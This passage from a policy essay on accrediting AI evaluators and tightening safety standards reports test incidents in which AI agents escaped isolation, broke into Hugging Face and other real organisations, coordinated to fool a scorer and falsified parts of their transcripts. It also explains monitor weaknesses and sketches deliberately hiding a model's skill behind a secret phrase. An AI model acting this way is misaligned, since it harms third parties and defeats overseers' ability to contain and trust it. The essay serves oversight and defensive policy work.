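A standard could instead set an earlier trigger. Suppose the threshold is a cyberattack that would take a skilled person 20 hours, and the length of attack that models can complete doubles every T months. If a security upgrade takes L months, work has to start when models reach 20 × 2^(−L/T) hours. With a doubling time of four months, a three-month upgrade has to start at about 12 hours. An upgrade that takes a year, perhaps because it needs new buildings or hardware, has to start at 2.5 hours. A real trigger should be lower than these figures to leave room for a sudden jump between versions.

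### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, mainly an unreleased research model, in an environment it believed was isolated. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents found previously unknown flaws in shared software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They then took full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI's security team noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported the intrusion. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its customers' data.

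Software flaws were only part of the cause. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards from its public products or the monitors that check a model's written reasoning. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what was happening. They repaired the software, and the tests resumed.

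The test gave agents a reason to look elsewhere. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those may have had no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research found during six days at OpenAI. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

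METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so that the record showed a different command from the one they had run. These cases were small. But a model may be able to change its transcripts, so an evaluator that uses them to prove containment also needs network logs that the model cannot reach.

The investigation had limits that an accreditor should try to remove. OpenAI chose the dates in scope, excluded its own response and planned fixes, and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It says OpenAI was forthcoming and supplied more data when asked. It admits that some of its judgement calls in drafting and redaction were affected by worry that companies would be discouraged from inviting investigators. METR stands by its conclusions, but investigators with an accreditor's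 mandate would not depend on an invitation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants such investigations to examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, which could take weeks or months.

### Open connections at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during six of 141,006 test runs. All six runs involved environments from Irregular, a company that tests models for frontier developers. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

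In one case, the imaginary target shared its name with a real company, and the model reached a database with several hundred rows of that company's records. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic initially managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A letter published by Rep. Casar's office said that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

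Anthropic at first considered the incidents more an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that its models had also been reckless and had dismissed good evidence that they were on the real internet. In a simulated repeat of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which is still far too often for an evaluator to rely on a model to stop itself.

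Meta and OpenAI also disclosed that their models had attacked real targets during Irregular's tests, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that a spokesperson called Meta's case the same environment problem others had already disclosed. Google is also an Irregular customer, but The Record does not list it among the developers that disclosed an incident.

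Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the public disclosures to a single test scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that its first three incidents involved three different scenarios. Irregular also does not give a total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". An accreditor could not accept such a report as evidence that the problem was over.

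Irregular explains that the problem was hard to spot because a cyber test produces logs full of attacks, nearly all of them legitimate, and the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. Developers also usually want results within 48 to 72 hours. Reading a small sample of transcripts would not have helped much. A reviewer who read a random 1% of Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six bad ones. A 95% chance would have required reading about 39% of the runs, or 55,000 transcripts. Evaluators therefore need software that monitors every run as it happens.

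Government testers had trouble too. In a test that began on 25 July, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would, but it did not tell them clearly what else they could do online. OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute identified 19 events outside the test's scope, two of them involving an OpenAI model. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days into the test, whereas Irregular took months to discover its problems. The institute contained the activity within about an hour of detection, found no harm and, unlike Irregular, published the number of incidents.

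### Containment belongs in accreditation

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's report on protecting model weights, so the company had security expertise. An accreditor that looked only at staff qualifications would probably have approved it. Finding the fault required checking whether the test machines could reach the internet.

OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same kind of test. Evaluators have to switch such safeguards off to test a model's capabilities, so the test environment has to provide the protection instead.

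Anthropic now asks outside cyber testers to work without internet access by default and to check the isolation before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the environment under close supervision, confirm that each task has a solution, and state what the model may and may not attack. A monitor has to follow each run and stop it if the model goes beyond those limits.

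These are good rules, but currently each developer sets them for the organisations that evaluate its models. A developer could use strict security terms to keep out an evaluator it disliked. If an accreditor set and checked the rules, the developer would have less excuse to refuse, and the evaluator would not have to satisfy five slightly different sets of rules.

A minimum list for developers might look like this:

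| Developer's duty | How an outside security assessor could check it |
|---|---|
| Protect weights against the attackers specified for the model's capability threshold | Have a team with comparable skills try to steal a dummy file |
| Keep a full list of copies of the weights and of everyone who can reach them | Search for unlisted copies and compare the access list with system logs |
| Block outgoing traffic from computers that hold weights, except for approved uses | Try to send harmless data out |
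| Monitor internal training and tests as well as public products | Stage a harmless escape and time the response |
| Follow up warnings and give named staff the power to stop a run | Trace a sample of past warnings from first report to final decision |

The list of copies matters because a well-guarded data centre does little to protect weights stored elsewhere. A speaker in FAR.AI's talk *Security* said that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops.

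The accreditor would apply a different list to evaluators:

| Evaluator's duty | How the accreditor could check it |
|---|---|
| Isolate every test by default and get written agreement from the developer for any internet access | Try to contact an outside server from the test machines just before a run |
| Give models solvable tasks and clear limits | Run a known solution to each task and read the instructions |
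| Monitor every run and stop one that breaks the limits | Insert a fake violation without warning the staff on duty |
| Keep logs where the model cannot alter them | Compare transcripts with separately stored network records |
| Issue temporary credentials for each job | Try old credentials after the job ends |
| Lock up hazardous test material and limit who can see it | Inspect the store and compare its contents and visitors with the records |
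| Keep each developer's secrets from staff who work with its rivals | Compare staff assignments with document access logs |
| Tell the accreditor and any victims promptly about a breach | Run a practice incident and examine how the evaluator handled earlier ones |

The accreditor should repeat the isolation check whenever the environment changes, because someone may have opened a new connection since the last check.

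The standard also has to say how quickly monitoring must work. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Thirty minutes is a long time when hundreds of agents are sharing what they find. Anthropic's classifier blocks a suspicious action before it runs, which seems a better minimum for high-risk tests.

Monitors can also fail. Anthropic found that a monitor that reviews transcripts after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor therefore shouldn't rely on the model's description of its environment, and an evaluator should check that description against network records. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment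 problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve. An accreditor might have to forbid some tests until an evaluator can show that its environment is secure enough for the model.

Strict isolation cuts the model off from the internet, which real attackers use, and Irregular argues that this makes some tests less realistic. An evaluator could often copy the necessary tools and web pages into the closed environment beforehand. Where copies aren't enough, the evaluator should have to explain why, list the sites the model may reach and block the rest.

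### Does wider access make theft easier?

Developers can reasonably object that every evaluator with access to a model is another target for thieves. Suppose a developer works with five evaluators, each with an independent 2% chance of a serious breach in a year. The chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%.

The damage from a breach at an evaluator depends on what the evaluator holds. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that deeper access could expose a model's design, its safeguards' weaknesses and ways to get around them. A malicious evaluator could also use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to help with an attack. But evaluators can examine much of a model's internal workings through a controlled connection, without receiving the weights. A breach would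 then still be serious, but the thief would not get a permanent copy of the model.

For more sensitive work, evaluators can go to a secure testing facility. Charnock and colleagues describe document rooms, escorts, staff screening, temporary accounts and records of everything a visitor opens, all of which other industries already use. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information on site to only part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. METR's investigators had a version of this on-site access during their six days at OpenAI, and analysed more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

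Facilities protect files better than they protect ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that somebody can give away a valuable technique in a brief conversation or learn one from a glance at a screen. An evaluator that works for several developers could unintentionally pass on such knowledge. Confidentiality agreements and separate teams reduce the risk, but inspectors cannot verify that people have forgotten what they saw.

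A developer that hosts the tests can watch the evaluators and decide which tools they bring in. A public facility would give evaluators more freedom and let small organisations share security that none of them could afford alone, but it would also be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. The weights would be safer if they stayed with the developer and evaluators connected from the public facility using their own tools. The accreditor could then inspect the facility. The developer could cut the connection if it saw an attempted theft, but would have to justify doing so to the accreditor.

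## How could the standards tighten as capabilities grow?

A standard that suits today's models may be too weak for next year's. Suppose that Heron, the invented model, can complete cyberattacks in January that would take a skilled person 10 hours, and that newer versions double that number of hours every four months. They would reach 20 hours in May, 40 in September and 80 the following January. A standards body could write stricter duties in advance, revise the standard on a schedule, or fix an acceptable level of risk and let evaluators update their methods. It could also bar developers from building more capable models until their safeguards improve.

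### Duties written in advance

Developers' own policies already use preset tiers, the subject of Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

A standard for Heron might have tiers at 5, 20 and 80 hours. In January the model is in the lowest tier, so the developer has to monitor how customers use it. In May it moves into the 20-hour tier, where an evaluator must also spend four weeks trying to defeat the safeguards, and the required security level rises. At 80 hours, the developer may offer the model only to vetted defenders. The developer knows all this a year ahead, so it can hire people and order equipment in time.

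Somebody has to write the duties for an 80-hour model before anyone has seen one, and the safeguards those duties require might not exist when the model arrives. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out in 2024 that nobody knew how to make models refuse harmful requests reliably, and that there was no guarantee of a solution on schedule. If the safeguards don't exist, a regulator would have to hold Heron back or waive the duty, and the standard should specify which. The top tier also has no upper limit, so a 300-hour model would have the same duties as an 80-hour one.

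*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes two preset thresholds for AI that does AI research, each with recommended measures and measurable indicators. The paper argues that competition may push companies to hand most of their software research to AI agents. Measurable indicators are especially useful in that case, because a company under such pressure has little reason to notice that it has crossed a vaguely worded threshold.

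### Revision on a schedule

A standards body could instead promise to review the whole standard at fixed intervals. It could then correct a threshold that turned out to be wrong, replace a weak test or drop a pointless duty.

Suppose the body reviews Heron's standard every six months and gives developers two months' notice of changes. If researchers discover a serious gap just after a review, a new rule won't apply for eight months. In that time, the length of attack that models can complete quadruples. With annual reviews and six months' notice, the longest delay is 18 months, and the length grows about 23-fold. The proposed FRONTIER Act would allow two years between reviews of its compute thresholds, long enough for a 64-fold increase at this rate.

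Companies can revise their own policies much faster. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier, requires a company committee to approve each change at least two weeks before it takes effect. The company publishes each change on the day of adoption and keeps a log of old versions. A public body would need longer, because outsiders should be able to comment before the decision.

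It would also need experts, since a review date in a statute achieves little without people to do the review. The policy writer Dean Ball claims in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* (June 2026) that the US administration fired a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him, and that the rest of the staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the spring.

### A fixed outcome with changing methods

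Under regulatory markets, government sets an outcome and private evaluators work out how to achieve it. Suppose government requires that a criminal who uses Heron to attack a company have at most a 1% chance of success per attempt. In January, the model without safeguards succeeds 10% of the time, so the safeguards have to block 90% of attempts that would otherwise succeed. By September, the model without safeguards succeeds 40% of the time, so the same standard has become much stricter and requires them to block 97.5%.

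Tighter standards also require more evidence. To show with 95% confidence that safeguards block at least 90% of attempts, an evaluator needs 29 independent attempts, all of them blocked. To show that they block at least 97.5%, it needs 119, again all blocked. The evaluator could start with simple tricks and add automated attacks later, as criminals do.

If a standard limits the success rate of each attempt, total harm can still grow with use. At a 1% success rate, 100 attempts a year produce one successful attack on average, and 10,000 produce 100. A limit on expected attacks per year would avoid this, but the evaluator would have to estimate how many attempts criminals will make.

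Nobody will observe enough real attacks to check either estimate. A threshold defined by an outcome, including the FRONTIER Act's broad one, therefore works better with a shared minimum test, although the test makes it somewhat less flexible.

### Limits that move only when safeguards improve

Preset tiers let Heron's developer build the 20-hour version before adding the required safeguards, whereas a capability limit requires the safeguards first. Suppose the limit is 20 hours, and an accreditor will raise it to 40 once an evaluator confirms that the developer's monitors catch 99% of staged sabotage attempts. The developer reaches the limit in May, but its monitors don't pass until August, so it has to wait three months before exceeding 20 hours. In the meantime, it can still sell the existing version and work on monitoring.

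OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggested years ago that the most advanced developers might agree to limit the growth of computing power for new models, and called for public standards on when to stop a training run. The change came in November 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed limits that depend on capabilities and safeguards.

Evaluators can only measure a 20-hour capability once a model has it, so a developer subject to this kind of limit needs a warning during training. This is probably the best argument for using perplexity, which a developer can measure throughout a training run.

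### OpenAI's successive thresholds

Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own log-perplexity figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November as a first step towards common limits. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. An OpenAI model began to solve open mathematics problems at about 0.76.

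If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 assigned the correct next token a typical probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%. The model at 0.76 assigned it 47%. At 0.70, where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities, the probability would be about 50%. These differences are small for such large changes in ability, so a limit would require very careful measurement.

Pachocki's example of progress in monitoring that would justify raising a limit is a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. If the limit were 0.72, Heron's developer would have to stop a training run when it reached that figure, even if no evaluator had yet found a dangerous skill.

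A perplexity limit could also miss large gains in capability. Mowshowitz notes that the measure covers only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, and that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from having models reason at length. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

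The measurements come from text in OpenAI's internal codebase, which other developers can't use. If OpenAI shared the text, rivals could train on it and lower their scores without making their models more capable. An accredited evaluator could solve this by holding a secret collection of text and scoring every developer's models on it.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out the wider proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how smart superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may become relative to people. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each capability threshold. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), perplexity and other evaluations would determine the thresholds, and the criteria for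 passing the first would focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing.

OpenAI does not give a value for the first threshold, specify a test of monitorability or say who would judge it. Altman called the November proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. In September, OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory rules with independent assessment and evaluations before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A judge appointed under such rules would make the November proposal much stronger, because otherwise each company could decide that its own monitoring was good enough.

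### Amodei's five rules

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his proposal on the same day. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls it an early outline of possible legislation. The table draws on the fuller account in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

| Rule | What it would require | What still needs defining |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Developers assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use it internally, and report serious incidents | What counts as an adequate assessment |
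| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security; regulators can block training, internal use or release | How much risk is unacceptable |
| Embedded evaluators | Developers give outsiders access similar to an employee's, on the model of bank supervision | How much a developer may withhold as a trade secret |
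| Speed limit on self-improvement | Developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next ones, except for safety work; an agency can extend the wait | What counts as "much more capable" and as safety work |
| Pacing | An agency sets capability thresholds, and developers may not train or deploy models beyond them without matching improvements in safety | The thresholds, and what counts as a matching improvement |

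The fifth rule is a capability limit. For Heron, the agency could set the limit at 20 hours and refuse to raise it until the monitors passed. Amodei prefers a capability limit to a cap on computing power but proposes no numbers.

The speed limit works differently because it applies however good the safeguards are. Suppose each version of Heron takes 120 days to develop and needs the previous version's help from the start. The developer could produce about three versions a year without a wait, and between 1.7 and two with one. If automation cut development to 30 days, the developer could produce twelve without a wait but only three or four with one. The rule therefore matters most when AI research speeds up sharply, which fits Amodei's comparison to a "control rod" in a reactor, quoted by Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. But the wait limits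 only how often new versions arrive, so a developer could respond by making each version a bigger improvement.

Anthropic plans a voluntary trial of 14 days, according to the Greek technology site Infocom. In the faster example, that would still allow about eight versions a year. The trial could show whether staff can follow the rule, but it would do little to slow a company down.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports the risk assessments but doubts that anyone can write reporting requirements that an unwilling company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's SB 53 and another for its own purposes. Accredited evaluators could check a report against the company's records, but only if a standard defined what an adequate report contains.

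Others object to companies writing the rules at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's first essay in September by asking whether the industry should police itself, and observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. This objection is a good reason for a public body to choose the thresholds, and Amodei does want an agency to set the limits. But it isn't evidence that the five rules are bad.

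Some legislators want a permanent limit on AI capabilities. Rep. Greg Casar and Sen. Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei believes that developers can build such systems safely, and that a pause would let authoritarian states build them first. The disagreement is largely about whether any test could justify raising the limit. A test seems possible if the safeguards only have to handle a model slightly more capable than the last, but nobody has described one for a system far beyond human ability.

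### Why tests expire

All of these approaches need tests that are hard enough for the newest models. When Epoch AI, a research organisation, launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

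The two scores come from different problem sets. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version with 43 problems in this tier, after addressing errors in 42% of problems across the whole benchmark. The corrections explain little of the change in score. Even if 42% of the tier's original problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% would have meant solving about 9% of the rest.

METR's software tasks are also nearly at the limit of what they can measure. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A cyber suite with the same 16-hour limit could measure Heron at ten hours in January but couldn't establish in May whether Heron had crossed the 20-hour threshold.

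A test suite stays useful for T × log₂(H), where T is the time it takes for the length of task models can complete to double, and H is the headroom, or the longest task the suite can measure divided by the longest that current models can complete. A suite that measures up to 80 hours gives Heron eightfold headroom, or three doublings. It would last nine months if task length doubled every three months, a year if every four, and 21 months if every seven. A standard should therefore retire a test when models get close to its ceiling rather than on a fixed date. If the accreditor ordered a replacement once the best model reached a quarter of the ceiling, test writers would have eight months to prepare it at a four-month doubling time.

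That may not be enough, because long tasks are expensive. Suppose a suite needs 20 tasks of 80 hours each, and three experts attempt every task to establish how long it takes. That is 4,800 hours of skilled work, or well over two years for one person, before anyone tests a model. No evaluator would want to pay for this alone, which is another reason to share tests.

If Heron completes every task up to 16 hours long, the test is saturated, but the evaluator has still shown that Heron meets any threshold below that level. The test can't rule out that Heron is far more capable, so it isn't enough to clear a model under a standard that requires developers to rule out danger.

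### Standards that loosen

The most prominent change to a developer's policy so far has loosened it. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans 2025 Edition* describes Anthropic's earlier policy, which required preset safeguards for models that crossed a threshold and allowed the company to delay deployment or limit further training. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

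Anthropic replaced the old structure with published safety roadmaps and risk reports, so the public got more information but a weaker promise. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace. That is reasonable for a single company, but it makes the commitment weakest when competition is closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a significant lead.

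In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory in January. Anthropic can evidently be more cautious than its policy requires. But Amodei describes such measures as experiments, so outsiders cannot count on them.

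OpenAI gave itself similar flexibility in April 2025. AiNews quotes a clause that lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed. It must also disclose the adjustment, avoid meaningfully increasing the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the industry's.

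The same revision gave less weight to deception and persuasion. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake as models became more persuasive. Another researcher thought OpenAI's terms of service could reasonably address the problem.

Loosening a standard is sometimes justified. If a large trial showed that a model gave novices no useful help with biology, keeping expensive safeguards against biological misuse would waste effort. A rival's behaviour is a much worse reason to loosen a standard, because it doesn't make the model less dangerous. The table compares who could relax each rule and on what grounds.

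| Rule | Who could relax it | On what evidence | With what notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Anthropic | For a pause, whether it has a significant lead | Anthropic decides |
| OpenAI's 2025 clause | OpenAI | A rival's release and a confirmed change in risk | Public disclosure of the change |
| METR's template | A company committee | The company decides | Two weeks inside the company; none for the public |
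| OpenAI's shared thresholds | Not specified | Adequate safeguards, beginning with monitorability | Not specified |
| Amodei's pacing rule | A qualified agency | Matching improvements in safety | Not specified |

A common standard that binds every American developer removes much of Anthropic's reason for loosening, since no domestic rival could gain by ignoring it. It would not bind foreign developers, which is partly why Amodei wants his rules alongside tighter controls on chip exports to China. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, so that a weaker federal law would not override California's rules.

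The body that writes the standard should be able to relax it, but only on published evidence that the danger is smaller or the safeguards are better. An evaluator that the developer didn't choose should check that evidence. Sixty days' notice would give others time to find mistakes, and keeping an unnecessary safeguard in the meantime does limited harm. Tightening should be much quicker. After an incident like the Hugging Face attack, the body could impose a temporary rule within days and let it lapse after 90 days unless a full review confirmed it.

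### Predictability and speed

Fast changes to the standards are expensive for developers. Ball argues that companies recover a large part of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Ball also argues that in June 2026 nobody, including the US government, knew what a developer had to do to get a powerful model approved for release. Suppose Heron would earn $6 billion, spread evenly over six months. An unexpected two-month delay would cost about $2 billion if rival models still arrived on schedule. If the developer had known about the test a year earlier, it could have run much of it during training and lost far less.

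Ball also warns that a safety standard written that month might be irrelevant by September. Freezing the standard would therefore give developers certainty about rules that no longer reduced much risk. But different parts of a standard can change at different speeds. Developers need long notice of requirements for buildings, hardware and staff. They should also know years ahead when reviews will happen and what would justify an emergency change. Developers don't need a year's notice of new test questions, which work better if developers haven't seen them.

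It seems better to apply the current thresholds and tests to every release, and to protect developers only from late changes to paperwork and facilities requirements. If developers could instead follow the version of the standard that applied when they started training, and training and testing took six months, a model could be released under thresholds written when the best models completed tasks about a third as long as those the best models could complete at release.

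An expiry date also needs a default in case the body misses it. If the old rule lapsed, developers would gain from delaying its replacement. An old rule that imposes a duty should therefore stay in force until the body acts. When a test is saturated, the evaluator should report that it cannot rule out the danger, and the precautions for the next threshold should apply until a harder test is ready. That could be unfair to a developer whose model is safe, so the body would need a budget for writing new tests before the old ones become saturated.

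## How can an accreditor tell whether an evaluator is competent?

An accreditor can't learn much about an evaluator's competence from its verdicts on new models, because nobody knows what those models can do. If Heron, the invented model, has no dangerous skill, a weak evaluator and a strong one will both report finding none. If Heron does have one, the weak evaluator may miss it and write the same report. The accreditor therefore has to watch how evaluators work and test them on models whose abilities it already knows.

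### How laboratory accreditation works

*National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP) Procedures and General Requirements* (Leaman and Hackett, 2020) sets out how NIST, CAISI's parent agency, accredits testing laboratories. A laboratory applies for recognition in specific tests. NVLAP reviews documents describing how the laboratory manages its work, then sends assessors to the site. Assessors typically read records, question staff and watch them carry out a test, which accreditors call witnessing. The laboratory also takes proficiency tests, in which several laboratories often measure the same item and an organiser compares their results. A successful applicant gets a certificate and a "scope of accreditation", which lists the tests covered.

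A customer can learn more from the scope of an accreditation than from the certificate. For Heron's biology evaluator, the scope might include written tests and laboratory-planning tasks but not trials with human participants. If a developer hired the evaluator for such a trial, the accreditation would not cover that work.

NVLAP also approves the individuals who sign a laboratory's reports, and it requires the laboratory to notify it of changes that may affect the laboratory's abilities. Both rules would suit AI evaluation, where an organisation's skill in one field may depend on three or four people. If they all left for a developer, the accreditor would need to know before the organisation issued its next report.

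Accreditors keep checking laboratories after the first approval. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, NVLAP can make monitoring visits at any time between scheduled assessments. It can also impose sanctions of different strengths. ISO and IEC, the two international bodies that publish the main accreditation standards, define suspension as temporarily restricting all or part of an accreditation's scope, reduction as cancelling part of it, and withdrawal as cancelling all of it (ISO/IEC, 2017). If NVLAP proposes to revoke an accreditation, the laboratory has 30 days to appeal to NIST's director (*15 C.F.R. § 285.13*).

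Partial sanctions would have been useful in the case of Irregular, whose cyber simulations turned out to have open internet connections. An accreditor could have suspended only those simulations until Irregular passed an isolation check. For reports already issued, a sensible rule would require a public warning on any report that relied on the faulty method until someone had re-examined it.

### What the ISO standards cover

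| Standard | Organisations it covers | Who would use it in AI |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditors | Whoever accredits the evaluators |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Evaluators that measure a model's capabilities |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies, which examine something and judge whether it meets requirements | Evaluators that check safeguards or security |
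| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | Auditors of a developer's policies and procedures |

ISO/IEC 17025 is the closest match for capability testing. It covers the competence, impartiality and consistent operation of laboratories of any size (ISO/IEC, 2017). But a laboratory can meet it without being independent in the way the public might expect. NVLAP accepts manufacturers' in-house laboratories unless the rules for a particular field forbid it, so OpenAI's own testing team could in principle apply. ISO/IEC 17020 sorts inspection bodies by independence. According to European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards*, a March 2026 revision cut its categories from three to two: type A, for fully independent third parties, and another for everyone else. An AI scheme could require the equivalent of type A.

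A developer or legislator would be wrong to start with ISO/IEC 42006 just because its title includes "artificial intelligence". It sets rules for organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on managing AI responsibly (ISO/IEC, 2025). The headings in its table of contents cover auditors' competence, audit time, surveillance and suspension, but not testing a model. An auditor who meets the standard should be able to check that a developer has assigned responsibility for biological risk and reviews that risk every year, but may not be able to tell whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work.

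To judge a laboratory's technical competence, specialist assessors have to examine its staff, its equipment and the validity of its test methods. ILAC's *Why use an Accredited Laboratory?*, a brochure from the international association of laboratory accreditors, points out that a certificate under ISO 9001, a general standard for managing quality, doesn't specifically evaluate technical competence. A company can consistently follow a bad method. Decades ago, many laboratories held ISO 9001 certificates and customers took them as proof of good results, an impression that an older text from NIST calls misleading.

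### Different skills for different dangers

Brundage and colleagues propose a basic credential in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with separate endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and alignment. People without the credential could still do limited technical work on a team. This would let evaluators use graduate students and academics, who have many of the necessary skills but have never conducted an audit.

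The table suggests what each speciality might require.

| Field | What the team must be able to do | How the accreditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Identify the laboratory steps that stop novices, and turn them into safe tasks | Have the team mark a set of model answers that experienced virologists have already marked |
| Cyberattacks | Build a realistic network, isolate it and attack it by hand | Give staff an unfamiliar network and watch them work |
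| Automated AI research | Train models and judge whether an experiment is sound | Ask for a known training result on a fixed computing budget |
| Loss of control | Notice when a model holds back, cheats or hides what it did | Plant sabotage in a large set of transcripts |
| Safeguards | Get around refusals and monitoring | Supply a safeguard with a known flaw |

Some biology and nuclear tests need classified information, so a few evaluators would need staff with security clearances. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues warn against overstating this need in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* Much biological testing can measure unclassified things, such as how well a model helps someone fix a failed experiment. An accreditor that demanded clearances for all biology work would exclude most university laboratories and foreign evaluators for little benefit.

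Few organisations will have all these skills, so evaluators will hire one another. Brundage and colleagues would put a lead auditor in charge of the whole job, including subcontractors' work. They acknowledge that a lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor that does everything. The accreditor should therefore look at who runs the tests. If a large accounting firm wins the contract and sends the cyber work to a six-person company, that company needs the cyber accreditation.

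### Testing evaluators on a model with known abilities

A proficiency test shows whether an evaluator finds the capabilities a model has, whereas CVs and site visits only suggest that it should be able to. No accreditor appears to run such a test for frontier models yet, but the technique for building one exists. Thurnherr and colleagues note that researchers have trained models to hide particular capabilities when tested. This is worrying for evaluators, whose tests could miss those capabilities, but an accreditor could use such models to check whether an evaluator finds what was hidden.

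Suppose an accreditor trains a model to break into a certain kind of network, then trains it to fail at this unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. The accreditor uses the phrase to confirm that the skill is still there. Evaluators get the model but not the phrase, and have five days to report whether the model crosses the threshold. A team that only tries a few prompts will probably report that it doesn't. A team that trains the model further on similar tasks has a good chance of bringing the skill back. In a biology test, the hidden skill could be a procedure for a harmless microbe.

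Some of the test models should have no hidden skill, and the accreditor has to count false alarms as well as misses. Otherwise, an evaluator could pass by calling every model dangerous.

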